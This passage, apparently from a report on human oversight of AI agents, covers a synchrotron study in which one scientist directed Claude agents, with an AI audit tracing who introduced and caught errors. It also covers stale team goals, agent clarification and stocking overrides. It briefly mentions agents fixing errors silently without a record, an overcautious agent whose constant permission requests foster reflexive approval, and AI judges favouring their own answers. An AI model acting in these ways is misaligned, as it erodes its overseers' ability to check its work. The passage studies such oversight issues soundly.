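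The person needs those powers in practice, and enough time and expertise to use them. Answering for the work should mean making sure the checks take place and stopping the work if they fail, not taking the blame for everything. If the scientist had the trace and never asked how many flies the agent used, she is responsible for missing the problem. If the software hid the substitution, or the laboratory gave her ten minutes to review a week of analysis, its builder or the laboratory should answer for that part.

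## One scientist and a team of agents at an X-ray instrument

The fly researchers could take their time over a review because the videos would still be there the next day. Scientists using a shared instrument have it only for a fixed number of shifts, so they may be unable to repeat a measurement if they discover an error afterwards. They also learn things during those shifts that change what they want to measure.

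*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents at a synchrotron, a ring-shaped machine that produces very bright X-rays. The sessions were weeks apart and totalled more than 50 active hours. The agents operated the instrument, analysed the images and ran the software that chose where to measure next. The system kept every message, so the researchers could later trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error in the record.

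The synchrotron was NSLS-II, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The main sample was a thin film of microscopic semiconductor rods. In some places the rods lie flat in layers, and in others they stand upright in a hexagonal pattern. Films like this could emit polarized light, but only if the rods point the same way across the film, so the scientist wanted to map how they were arranged. X-rays that pass through a spot on the film scatter into a pattern of peaks, which shows how the rods there are packed.

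### The agents and the measurement loop

The system, VISION-CC, uses a feature of Claude Code that lets several agents work as a team. As Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains, one agent leads the team and assigns tasks, but the user can also message any of the others directly. Anthropic still labels the feature experimental. In the X-ray study, the work was divided like this:

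| Participant | Job |
|---|---|
| Scientist | Sets the goals, approves changes and inspects the results |
| Team Lead | Turns the goals into tasks for the specialist agents |
| Operator | Runs the instrument |
| Analyst | Extracts measurements from the X-ray images |
| GP agent | Sets up the program that chooses the next position |
| Writer | Produces live plots and reports |

The agents did not discuss each measurement. They wrote and adjusted three ordinary programs, which ran separately and communicated through text files:

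1. The selection program writes the next position to a file.
2. The instrument program reads the position, moves the sample, takes an X-ray image and announces that it is ready.
3. The analysis program extracts the quantities the scientist cares about, such as the brightness of a peak, and adds them to a log.
4. The selection program reads the new entry, updates its map of the sample and chooses another position.

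These programs used established scientific software for their calculations, so the language model did not have to produce the numbers itself. But if an agent connected or configured that software incorrectly, the mistake could affect every measurement until somebody noticed.

The selection program uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the result at every unmeasured position and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule then turns the predictions into a choice. One of the rules in the study scores each position as

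*score = predicted value + weight × uncertainty*

and measures the position with the highest score. Here are three possible positions, with invented numbers:

| Position | Predicted brightness | Uncertainty | Score with weight 1 | Score with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in a known bright region | 90 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| B, in a little-explored region | 70 | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| C, at the edge of the bright region | 50 | 15 | 65 | 80 |

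The instrument goes to A with a weight of 1 and to B with a weight of 2. The scientist also used a rule for finding boundaries that favours uncertain positions where the predicted value changes sharply, and this rule would probably choose C. A small change to the program can therefore send the instrument to a different part of the sample.

### Stopping the agents

The Operator reached the instrument through a separate bridge program, which the scientist could close at any time to disconnect the agents immediately. The scientist could also type commands as usual and interrupt a motor by hand. NSLS-II's *Interruptions* describes a less disruptive option in Bluesky, the software that controls data collection. Pressing Ctrl+C once pauses the measurement at the next convenient point, and a person can resume it later.

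The scientist can close the bridge on suspicion alone, as with the hold on the refund payments. However, beamtime passes while the agents are disconnected, and closing the bridge cannot restore a sample that the X-rays have already altered.

The main protection against physical damage was a set of motor limits, which worked whether or not the scientist or the agents noticed a problem. *Lightfall* (2026), which describes a similar control system and shares two authors with the X-ray study, likewise recommends that device controllers and safety hardware refuse unsafe commands from either a person or an AI. These limits protect people and equipment, but they cannot prevent measurements that are safe but scientifically useless.

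The Operator was also cautious and asked permission even to change the sample's name slightly. Luthra and colleagues mention this as a sign of safety, but frequent requests about harmless actions led Claude Code's users to approve prompts by reflex.

### Changing the goal during a session

In the first session, the scientist began by looking for where the peak from the upright rods was brightest. The scientist moved the search area, changed how the selection program allowed for noise, and asked for it to use two measures of the peak instead of one. The team then switched to a different sample and changed the selection rule to focus on bright regions.

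In the second session, an observation by the scientist became a new goal. The scientist thought measurement 460 had an extra peak. The Team Lead agreed and asked the Analyst to compare the measurement with its neighbours. The Analyst's first program missed the peak. The Analyst then looked at a plot of the curves, saw roughly where the peak was, and wrote a second program that located it. The agents concluded that the peak was real and probably came from a small, separate region. The scientist had the loop search for the place where this peak was strongest, and later switched to the boundary rule to find the region's edge.

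The goal of the third session was to map the direction of both the flat and the upright rods. This required several Gaussian processes, a test for whether each structure was present, and a new balance between exploring uncertain places and following sharp changes.

A plan written at the start of any session would have been out of date within hours. The scientist could keep the agents from following an outdated plan by telling them as soon as the goal changed, whereas a group of people may not discover that their plan is out of date until their next meeting.

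#### How quickly the changes took effect

Luthra and colleagues timed 23 changes to the running loop that the scientist requested. The median wait for a measurement from the changed loop was 22 minutes if counted from the request, or 12 minutes if counted from the moment the scientist gave final approval.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes timed | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Median time from request to first new measurement | 15 minutes | 22 minutes | 53 minutes |
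| Median time from final approval to first new measurement | 11 minutes | 17 minutes | 14 minutes |

The changes in the third session took the longest when measured from the request, but not when measured from the approval. So much of the extra time came before approval, presumably while the scientist and the agents worked out more complicated changes. Faster coding would not have saved much of that time.

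According to Luthra and colleagues, an autonomous experiment at this beamline used to need three experts, in data collection, analysis and optimization. They estimate that a basic experiment took roughly six hours to set up and that each later modification took a few hours. Complex changes could wait months for the next round of beamtime. NSLS-II's *Applying for Beam Time* helps explain the delay, since the facility works in four-month cycles and scientists must request time in each one. Compared with that wait, the 47 minutes the agents took to set up the new steering by rod direction is impressive.

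The comparison is informal, however. Nobody timed a team of experts making the same changes, and the six-hour figure is a general estimate. Setup with the agents took 113, 100 and 133 minutes in the three sessions. Luthra and colleagues expect a basic setup to take about an hour in future, but they got that figure by adding the shortest time for each step across the sessions, and no single session was that fast.

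Timing also stopped at the first measurement, whether or not the change worked as the scientist intended, so a loop that started promptly but failed to apply a new setting would still have a short time.

### How the audit traced each error

The three sessions produced 4,794 messages and about 6.6 million tokens, almost all from the agents. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly five million words, which would take more than 340 hours to read at 240 words a minute, though much of it was code or messages between agents. The agents also changed about 27,000 lines of the loop's code. One scientist could not have followed all of this during 50 hours of work.

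Keeping the record still makes a later review much better. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had AI auditors check the output of automated research systems for four kinds of planted or known flaws. The auditors identified each kind far more accurately with the logs and code than with only the final paper.

Luthra and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the X-ray sessions after they had ended. The audit traced errors in four steps:

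1. Two AI raters label each message by its purpose, such as an idea, a decision, a finding or a correction, without seeing who sent it.
2. Two separate passes read the relevant messages in context and list every correction, which means a contribution that shows an earlier claim or action to be wrong. If only one pass finds a correction, two of three further AI checkers must confirm it.
3. For each correction, the audit looks for the message that contained the original error, the one in which somebody first caught it, and the one that reported the fix. At least two of three checkers must agree on each link.
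4. The senders of those messages get the credit for introducing, catching and fixing the error.

The scientist once gave the agents the wrong data folder, and the Team Lead noticed and corrected the mistake. The audit would record that the scientist introduced the error and the Team Lead caught it. In some cases, the audit found no message that introduced the error, and many errors needed no fix because they were only false beliefs.

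### Who caught the errors

The audit found 392 corrections. In each session, between 59% and 68% of them involved two or more participants.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Corrections involving two or more participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Team Lead's errors that the scientist caught | 12 of 53 (23%) | 4 of 73 (5%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |
| Specialist agents' errors that the scientist caught | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 8 of 64 (12.5%) | 15 of 57 (26%) |
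| All agents' errors that the scientist caught | 15 of 77 (19%) | 12 of 137 (9%) | 26 of 121 (21%) |
| Scientist's errors that an agent caught | 4 of 5 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 7 |

One participant introduced, caught and fixed the error in only 7–13% of the corrections. The rest were shared between participants, but those participants didn't necessarily check each other's work. For example, a correction counted as shared if the Team Lead noticed its own mistake and asked the Analyst to repair it. The percentage of shared corrections may also be too high, because an agent that quietly corrected itself left no message for the audit to find.

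Across the sessions, the scientist caught 53 of the agents' 335 traced errors, or about 16%. The agents caught the rest, and in many cases an agent caught its own error. They could do this partly because each agent had different information. In the second session, for instance, the specialists often corrected what the Team Lead said about the specialists' programs.

The scientist's share of the catches was also lowest in that session. The Team Lead had a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), so the software had to compress its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. Luthra and colleagues suggest this helps explain why the other agents caught so many of the Team Lead's errors. Their explanation is reasonable, but the work also differed between sessions. The scientist's lower share also does not show that the scientist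 was less careful.

There is also no good evidence that the scientist became better at catching the specialists' errors. The rise from 12.5% to 26% between the second and third sessions is just short of statistical significance by a simple calculation. That calculation also assumes the errors are independent, which errors from the same session are not.

#### What the scientist noticed

A typing mistake is counted the same as a fault that spoils the experiment, but many of the errors the scientist caught mattered to the science. In one case, the instrument had begun to favour upright rods instead of the flat ones it was meant to study, and the Team Lead and the GP agent then found a bias in the selection rule. In another, the Analyst had calculated rod directions from images that had no valid peaks.

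The scientist also spotted an odd value for the direction of the rods. The Team Lead traced it to a wrong image that was included by mistake when the agents filled in results for earlier measurements. Changing goals partway through creates this risk because the team may have to reanalyse old data to answer the new question.

The scientist often noticed such problems in the Writer's plots, while the agents tended to find errors in code and logs. Luthra and colleagues see these abilities as complementary. According to the audit, the scientist made just one fix in the three sessions. The scientist only had to recognise that something looked wrong, and an agent could then search the code for the cause.

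The system may be less useful to a beginner than to an expert, because the agents reduced the expertise needed to build the loop more than the expertise needed to judge its results. Luthra and colleagues hope that agents will make these experiments accessible to people who lack the coding skills, but someone who cannot tell the pattern of flat rods from that of upright ones would probably have missed the bias in the selection rule.

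The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors. Besides the wrong folder, these included a number off by a factor of ten and an inaccurate distance between the sample and the detector. In the third session, when the scientist said that no data had been collected yet, the Team Lead pointed to files on the disk. An agent that deferred to the scientist would not have flagged these errors.

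### The minimum step that did not change

One correction in the third session began with the minimum step, the setting that controls how finely the loop can space its measurements. The configured value was 0.01 mm. The correction went like this:

1. The Team Lead checked the setting and confirmed it.
2. The loop continued to measure, but only at positions on a grid of 0.05 mm.
3. The Writer plotted the positions that the instrument had actually measured.
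4. The scientist looked at the plot and noticed that the spacing was still 0.05 mm.
5. The GP agent found that the program was not applying the setting properly, and corrected it.

The defect was silent because the loop ran without an error and the setting was correct. The Team Lead had accurately confirmed the setting, and checking it again would have given the same answer. The plot helped because it was based on what the instrument had done and did not depend on the setting. Similarly, comparing labels with the original video could reveal the shifted frames in the fly study.

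The coarse grid may have done little harm to the map, because the X-ray beam was between 0.1 and 0.2 mm wide and neighbouring measurements overlapped on both grids. But the same kind of fault in the exposure time could ruin a sample.

A simple program could also have caught the defect. If the loop chose evenly among positions on a 0.01 mm grid, one in five would fall on the 0.05 mm grid in each direction, or one in 25 in both. Three in a row would do so by chance once in 15,625 times. A real selection program does not choose evenly, but a dozen such positions would still justify an alert. Luthra and colleagues recommend automatic checks for operational matters like this, which would leave the scientist more time for interpretation. Somebody still has to think of each check, though, and the scientist found this fault without expecting it.

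### How reliable is the audit?

Luthra and colleagues asked two people and two OpenAI models to repeat samples of the audit's work. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two raters will sometimes agree by luck:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In one sample, the audit and a human annotator agreed on 60% of the messages, but they would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so kappa was only 0.16.

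Luthra and colleagues report that 61–67% of all messages involved interpretation, but the figure is rough because the audit applied this label much more freely than the two people did. The two people also did not agree well with each other on whether a message in that sample contained interpretation or judgement. Agreement on a message's purpose was moderate. The audit matched the two people about as well as they matched each other, and the sample included many deliberately difficult cases.

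The error tracing depends more on the links between messages. One human annotator checked 21 corrections and accepted the whole chain, including who got the credit, in 18 of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 64% to 97%. The two OpenAI models checked all 392 corrections; one accepted 84% and the other 79%. When Luthra and colleagues kept only the corrections that both models accepted, 58–70% still involved two or more participants, so that finding is fairly robust, at least for the corrections the audit found.

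The human check was not fully independent. The annotators are listed as ET and GL, the initials of two of the study's authors, Esther Tsai and Gunik Luthra. They may have known more about the sessions than an outsider, but they had a stake in the result.

The audit used a Claude model to assess a team of Claude agents. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that AI models judging medical answers favoured their own, and that hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Tracing errors in a transcript is a different task, so a similar bias may not occur. But the result is a reason to rely more on the check by another company's models than on hiding the senders' names.

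AI models are also less accurate at identifying where an error occurred than who made it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method tested was markedly less accurate at identifying the faulty step than the faulty agent. The X-ray audit had an easier task because it started from a message that pointed out the error, but its totals for each participant are still probably more reliable than its account of any single correction.

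A confirmed chain does not prove that the correction was right. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns that checking where a result came from can establish only that the records agree with each other. If an agent mistakenly changed a sound result and nobody objected, the audit could count the change as a successful correction. The audit does search for later reversals, but it would find one only if somebody in the session had realised the mistake.

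#### The errors that nobody caught

The percentages cover only errors that somebody noticed. In the third session, the scientist caught 26 of the agents' 121 traced errors, or 21%. If another 60 had passed unnoticed, the scientist would have caught only 14% of the agents' errors and the team would have missed a third of them. The published figures would still be the same.

The high number of corrections in the second session, 162, could mean that the team checked its work well or that it made more mistakes. The audit's summary figures also omit the time between an error and its discovery, which determines whether a team can correct the error before the beamtime ends.

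The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether five agents caught more errors than one would have, or whether three human experts would have done better. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that the findings come from one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform, and may not apply elsewhere. A scientist who looked at the plots less often might have caught far fewer errors with the same agents.

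To measure what a team misses, researchers could plant known faults in the loop, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with the programmers' code. Few scientists would want to use scarce beamtime for deliberately faulty measurements. *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025), which reports other work at NSLS-II, describes testing agents offline in a digital twin, a software copy of the instrument. Researchers could plant a wrong grid or a biased selection rule in such a twin, record how long each team took to notice, and count the faults that remained at the end.

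## Research teams whose shared plans go out of date

Unlike the lone scientist at the X-ray instrument, a research team has several people who can change its goals, and some of their colleagues may not find out for days. An AI agent may never receive the change, because it works from whatever the team last wrote down. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens in three research settings and proposes ways to fix it.

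The third setting is the Assembly, a repository shared by the researchers' own team at Microsoft Research. It stores the team's files and keeps every earlier version.

| Setting | People | Dates in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science team working with large biological data sets | Four, in technical, scientific and computational roles | March to June | Two group interviews, four individual interviews, five observed working sessions, and some chats with Microsoft's assistant Copilot |
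| Machine-learning research team | Seven, in research and management roles | February to June | A workshop, seven individual interviews and a follow-up survey |
| The Assembly | The researchers' own team | March to October | Written reflections, meeting transcripts and the history of the files |

These accounts show how plans go out of date, but nobody measured how often this happened or how much work it spoiled. AI also helped analyse both team studies, though a researcher checked the themes against the original material.

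### Differences that surface only at meetings

The machine-learning team set objectives every quarter and planned its work in two-week sprints, each ending with a review. Smaller groups also met every week.

Members described times when everyone believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas about the priorities, the next steps or what would count as success. Because nobody had openly disagreed, the difference often went unnoticed until the next meeting. If the written objective is to make a model faster, for instance, one researcher might shorten the wait for its first word while another shortens the time it takes to finish, and both would be following the objective as written.

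The team's slides recorded its decisions, but rarely the trade-offs or rejected alternatives. Other information was scattered across chat channels, code repositories and personal notes. People who missed a meeting usually caught up by talking to a colleague, which left no record for anyone else.

Some members used agents to write code and run analyses. They reported that this increased the team's output and widened the gap between what it produced and what any one person understood. The agents had no way to check their work against a shared account of what the team wanted. A rough formula shows why faster output makes the delay more expensive:

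*work in doubt = output per day × working days until someone notices*

If a difference arises at a random point between weekly meetings, the next meeting is on average two and a half working days away. By then, a researcher who completes two analyses a day will have done an average of five, and one whose agent completes six a day will have 15. If the team notices the difference only at the fortnightly review, these averages double to 10 and 30. The daily rates are invented, and the team may not notice the difference at either meeting.

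### How an agent can follow the goal and do the wrong work

The Assembly holds the team's goals, specifications, meeting transcripts and documents, and work produced by agents. A specification, or spec, turns a goal into concrete expectations. Agents in the Assembly consult the goals and specs first, which is sensible as long as those goals and specs are up to date.

The team's thinking developed in meetings and while people edited documents, but its goal files tended to stay the same. A newer intention might be somewhere in the team's 186 meeting transcripts. It might also have come up in a conversation between a colleague and an agent, and those conversations did not enter the shared record. The team could not easily tell which material an agent was using.

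An agent can read the goal file correctly, make a sound plan and meet every written expectation, yet produce the wrong work because the goal is out of date. A reviewer who checks the work against the same file will approve it without seeing the defect. Lindley and colleagues do not describe a specific case of this, so the Assembly is evidence that goals go stale but not of how much damage stale goals do.

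Drift in the Assembly was mostly a gap between the files and the team's current thinking, while in the machine-learning team it was a gap between team members. Lindley and colleagues call both drift, and they don't consider all of it harmful. A statistician and a biologist may usefully interpret a project differently, as long as neither relies on work the other hasn't done.

### Preparing for one meeting

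The paper's main example is the team's preparation for a meeting with an engineering stakeholder. The aim was to demonstrate the team's technology and explore a collaboration. Here is the example as a cycle of four stages, with an invented change of plan in the third:

1. **Build.** The team agrees on the aim and writes it in a goal file. An agent helps to turn the goal into a spec with an outline and a timeline for the meeting.
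2. **Act.** The person responsible decides that both files are good enough to use. A second agent, set up to plan presentations, makes slides from them.
3. **Drift.** The team learns that the stakeholder has already seen the technology. Colleagues edit the slides to focus on a joint project, but the goal file still asks for a demonstration.
4. **Rebuild.** Before anyone uses the files again, the team decides whether the old aim still holds, updates the goal and tells the people who depend on it.

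If the team skips the last stage and asks the agent for a fresh set of slides, the demonstration will come back.

The files would also have gone out of date even if the plan had not changed. Once a meeting is over, its goal no longer applies, but the written goal looks the same as it did the day before. The presentation agent served several meetings in one week, so someone could easily reuse it with the wrong goal or with sources that had since changed.

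Lindley and colleagues therefore suggest asking about a file's status as well as its contents, including whether it is current or historical, whether it survived later edits or was superseded, and whether colleagues accept it. They also suggest asking whether the agent is still suited to its job. The answers depend on who is asking and what they intend to do, so a "current" label can itself go out of date.

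Asking all this before every action would be exhausting. The researchers reserve it for what they call consequential moments, when an action depends on something whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people. These moments include handing work to a colleague and returning to a project after a break. In the example, the team should check the goal before reusing the files for a different meeting, but it doesn't need to before correcting a spelling mistake on a slide.

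### One question, three answers

The science team built agreement more deliberately. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions, one at a time, about choices that people might otherwise have left unstated. The team called this a question loop and described the routine as "plan, question, question, final plan, then go on". Colleagues often gathered around one screen, debated each question and agreed on an answer, which then went into the spec.

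On one occasion, the agent asked three colleagues the same question and got three different answers. If it had asked only one of them, it would have received a clear answer and recorded it as the team's decision. The other two might not have found out until they saw the results. So the loop depended on the right people being present as well as on the agent's question.

The software was designed for one person to control the keyboard, so much of the discussion never reached the agent. The spec might include the answer the team had settled on but not the objections that had changed people's minds.

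The shared code showed what the agent had done but often not why, which caused trouble when work moved between specialists whose different expertise might be needed to check one analysis. For example, a statistician who receives an analysis with some samples missing needs to know whether the biologist excluded them because of a faulty instrument or because they looked odd. The code is the same in both cases, but only the faulty instrument is clearly a good reason. A one-line note would be enough to explain the exclusion. Lindley and colleagues recommend recording the reasons someone would later need to judge a decision, rather than every exchange.

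In the Assembly, some agents also put markers around the text they added to papers and linked it to log entries. Colleagues could then see which passages came from an agent and review them before they blended into the document. The team still has to check whether each passage is right and serves the current goal.

### Do agents ask when they should?

Question loops require agents that ask useful questions, and early language models rarely did. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 written conversations in which one person was teaching, supporting or persuading another. They had GPT-3.5 write that person's turns, given the same preceding conversation. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. For instance, teachers asked for clarification in 3.8%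 of their turns, and the model did so in 0.6%. The researchers also found that training models on the answers people prefer made them less likely to do these things.

In a later experiment, reported in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 to solve puzzles. One partner could see the target pattern and had to tell the other which four of 24 pieces to use and where to put them. In half of the pairs, the partner giving instructions could also see the other's progress.

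Pairs with this shared view solved more puzzles. Pairs without it asked for clarification and corrected each other less, even though they had more reason to ask questions and pairs of people in earlier experiments had done so. When one person asked the model whether a piece was in the right place, it replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next instruction. Another person told the model to rotate a piece and had to give the same correction again in the next puzzle.

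A colleague and an agent who work on the same files at different times are in a similar position to the pairs without a shared view. But the experiment covers only one model, a limitation its authors stress. Two of those authors also worked on the study of the three teams.

More recent models don't all have the same fault. *LHAW* (2026), a test that removes information from long tasks, found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any. Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. The most common fault overall was combining several questions into one, which supports the science team's practice of asking them one at a time. An AI judge classified the questions and an AI played the user who answered them, so the percentages are approximate.

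Telling an agent to ask when it is unsure may not be enough. When Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried prompting alone in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers propose training models to recognise when to ask and to ask better questions. Even that would not fully solve the problem of stale goals, because a stale goal may be clear. An agent has no reason to question a goal such as "demonstrate the technology" unless it learns that the plan has changed.

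### Why people give agents so little feedback

People could tell the agent that the plan has changed, but they often don't. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained feedback. Many of those conversations may not have needed any, so the researchers also interviewed 16 people about what they did when an AI system misunderstood them.

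Ten users complained that the system lost track of the context or the original goal. Most of the experienced users said they repeated or rephrased the request, and others started a new chat or finished the work themselves. Their comments were often vague, such as "Improve the flow". Some knew what they wanted but could not put it into words, and several of the inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback at all.

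Finishing the work alone is often quickest for one person, but in a team it can leave the original problem in place. If a colleague corrects the meeting slides by hand and says nothing, the goal file is still wrong, and the next person to use the agent will have to make the same correction.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether better tools would help. Twenty people completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a redesigned version that let them comment on particular passages and compare drafts. It also had a panel of model-generated questions to help them make vague complaints more specific.

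| Average per person | ChatGPT | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Length of each feedback message | 242 characters | 585 characters |
| Satisfaction with the result, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The improvement in how clearly the feedback was worded could be due to chance. The other changes in the feedback were statistically significant, but people were hardly more satisfied with what they had written. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. The study therefore shows that a better interface can get people to give more useful feedback, but it doesn't show that the extra effort leads to better work.

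### Do context files help?

To avoid repeating themselves, programmers often put their standing instructions in a context file, which the agent reads at the start of each task. The file may describe the project's layout, the tools to use and the team's conventions.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help agents solve programming problems. It used 300 established problems from popular projects and 138 new ones from 12 projects whose developers had written context files. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each problem without a context file and with an AI-generated one. They also attempted the new problems with the developers' files.

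The generated files made no significant difference to success. The average rate fell by 0.5% on the established problems and 2% on the new ones, while the cost of running the agents rose by 20% and 23% respectively. The developers' files raised success by 2.4%, which could also be chance, but they did significantly better than the generated files. They raised costs by about 19% on average, judging by the costs listed for each agent.

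The agents did follow the files. They used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. This is useful when the instructions are right, but an agent will probably follow outdated instructions just as closely.

Other studies disagree about the cost. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), agents with a context file had a median completion time about 29% shorter and produced 20% less text on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness on three Python projects, but could not rule out a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the context reduced wasted test runs. Whether a file saves money probably depends on what it contains and which agent reads it.

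These results apply only partly to research teams. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agents a detailed description of each new problem, so a context file had little left to add. A research team's goal file may contain decisions that an agent could not find anywhere else. None of the three studies compared current files with outdated ones. Gloaguen and colleagues advise including only what the agent can't learn from the project itself, which is still sensible for a team, if only because a shorter file is easier to keep up to date.

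### Eight recommendations, not yet tested

Lindley and colleagues end with eight design implications for systems that teams and agents share. These fall into three groups, based on whether they change what people and agents understand together, how they maintain that understanding, or when the system steps in. The last column applies each implication to the stakeholder meeting with a hypothetical example.

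| What it changes | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What people and agents understand | Help them judge whether a record still applies, as well as find it | The goal file shows that the meeting is over |
| | Make clear who knows what, who can decide and who must check | The spec names the person who approves the slides |
| | Show uncertainty and preserve useful disagreement | The file notes that one colleague prefers a different aim |
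| How they maintain it | Record the reasons for important decisions, including those from conversations | A note explains why the team dropped the demonstration |
| | Make clarification and feedback part of the work | The agent asks which aim matters more before it makes slides |
| | Help the team keep up its own conventions | The agent points out that the slides no longer match the goal |
| When the system steps in | Show a record's status only where it is relevant | People who rely on the goal learn that it has changed |
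| | Prompt a check before a consequential action, in proportion to the risk | The agent asks before it reuses the spec for another meeting |

The researchers developed the framework from the three cases, and no study has yet measured whether teams that adopt its recommendations waste less work. The researchers also acknowledge that their closeness to the Assembly may have influenced their account of it. The problems they describe are plausible and fit earlier research on teamwork, but so far only argument supports these particular remedies.

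#### What the repairs would cost

Asking more questions doesn't always help. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which gave coding agents incomplete problem descriptions, the improvement came mainly from questions whose answers the agent could act on. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that extra questions can waste people's time, and that irrelevant answers can cancel out the benefit of useful ones.

Lindley and colleagues accept this and would aim questions at points where the answer would change what happens next. As a rule of thumb, a question is worth asking when

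*chance that the answer changes the work × cost of the mistake it prevents > cost of asking*

Suppose three colleagues each spend four minutes on a question, or 12 minutes in total. If the question has a one-in-ten chance of preventing eight hours of wasted analysis, it saves 48 minutes on average and is well worth asking. If the mistake would take only ten minutes to fix, the same question takes 12 minutes and saves one on average. A loop of 20 such questions takes four hours of the team's time, so its length should depend on how much work will follow from the answers. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and the team may not foresee which question its members will disagree on.

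Keeping a file updated may be harder to sustain than asking questions, because the person who updates it often isn't the one who benefits. The Assembly's users study this problem, built their own tools for it and made a point of writing down their goals, yet they still struggled to agree on how to record them and to keep them current. A busier team with less interest in the subject would probably do worse.

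A team could reduce the work by keeping fewer goals and giving each one an owner and an expiry date. The goal for the stakeholder meeting could expire the morning after the meeting, and an agent would then have to ask before using it. If the plan changed the day before the meeting, somebody would still have to tell the agent.

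## Stock planners overriding an automated ordering system

Telling an automated system that circumstances have changed helps only if the person is right about the change. In shops, people correct automated stocking decisions every day, and researchers can use later sales to check whether the corrections helped.

An ordering system predicts how much of each product a store will sell and recommends what to stock. The staff who supervise it, called planners or merchants, can usually override it. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% at a chain that sells car parts.

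### Parts the system wanted to remove

The tool in the experiment flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool's recommendation in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and the merchant's decision in the rest. The main analysis covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores.

Random assignment matters here because merchants choose which recommendations to override. They may keep the parts they expect to sell well, so a simple comparison of overridden and accepted recommendations would mix the effect of overriding with differences between the parts. In the experiment, the tool decided on a part in some stores and a merchant decided on the same part in others.

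The average combines two opposite effects. Merchants increased profitability for products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, but reduced it for mature and declining products. A merchant might keep a slow-selling part for a recent car model because many of those cars will soon be old enough to need it, but might also keep a part for a disappearing model out of habit, which would tie up money in unsold stock.

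When the researchers varied the assumed cost of holding stock, the gain on a growth product was roughly three times the loss on a mature or declining one. Because the average effect was still a loss, growth products must have been a small minority. In several robustness checks, the average loss fell short of the usual 5% significance threshold, while the gain on growth products was clear in all of them.

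### Knowledge and noise

A planner can improve on the system when she knows something missing from its data. A new product has little sales history to learn from, and she may hear about a sudden change in demand before it affects any sales. *Why Artificial Intelligence Ordering Still Needs Real Knowledge*, a column for the fresh-produce trade in The Packer, gives examples such as bad weather, a college festival, or a store that roasts chillies outdoors and draws a crowd.

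People also override automated orders for reasons other than better information. According to *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of five supermarkets, managers may depart from automated advice because their incentives differ from the system's aim of minimising costs. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* describes a May 2026 report with a similar complaint about managers who override AI orders to avoid empty shelves. If customers complain to a manager about empty shelves and head office pays for the waste, the manager has a reason to order too much, even if doing so isn't in the company's interest.

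An override adds only noise when it is unrelated to the system's mistakes. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, report a second experiment, and their web appendix sets out the arithmetic. Leaving aside any constant bias,

*change in the variance of the error = variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the system's errors*

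The covariance is negative when planners tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. It has to be negative enough to outweigh the variance the adjustments add.

In this invented example with four products, the system's forecasts are alternately 10 units too high and 10 too low. The last column shows the average of the squared errors, which gives large errors more weight.

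| Planner | Adjustments | Remaining errors | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no changes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +10, −10, +10, −10 | 100 |
| Guesses, and picks the right direction twice | −6, −6, +6, +6 | +4, −16, +16, −4 | 136 |
| Picks the right direction three times | −6, +6, −6, −6 | +4, −4, +4, −16 | 76 |
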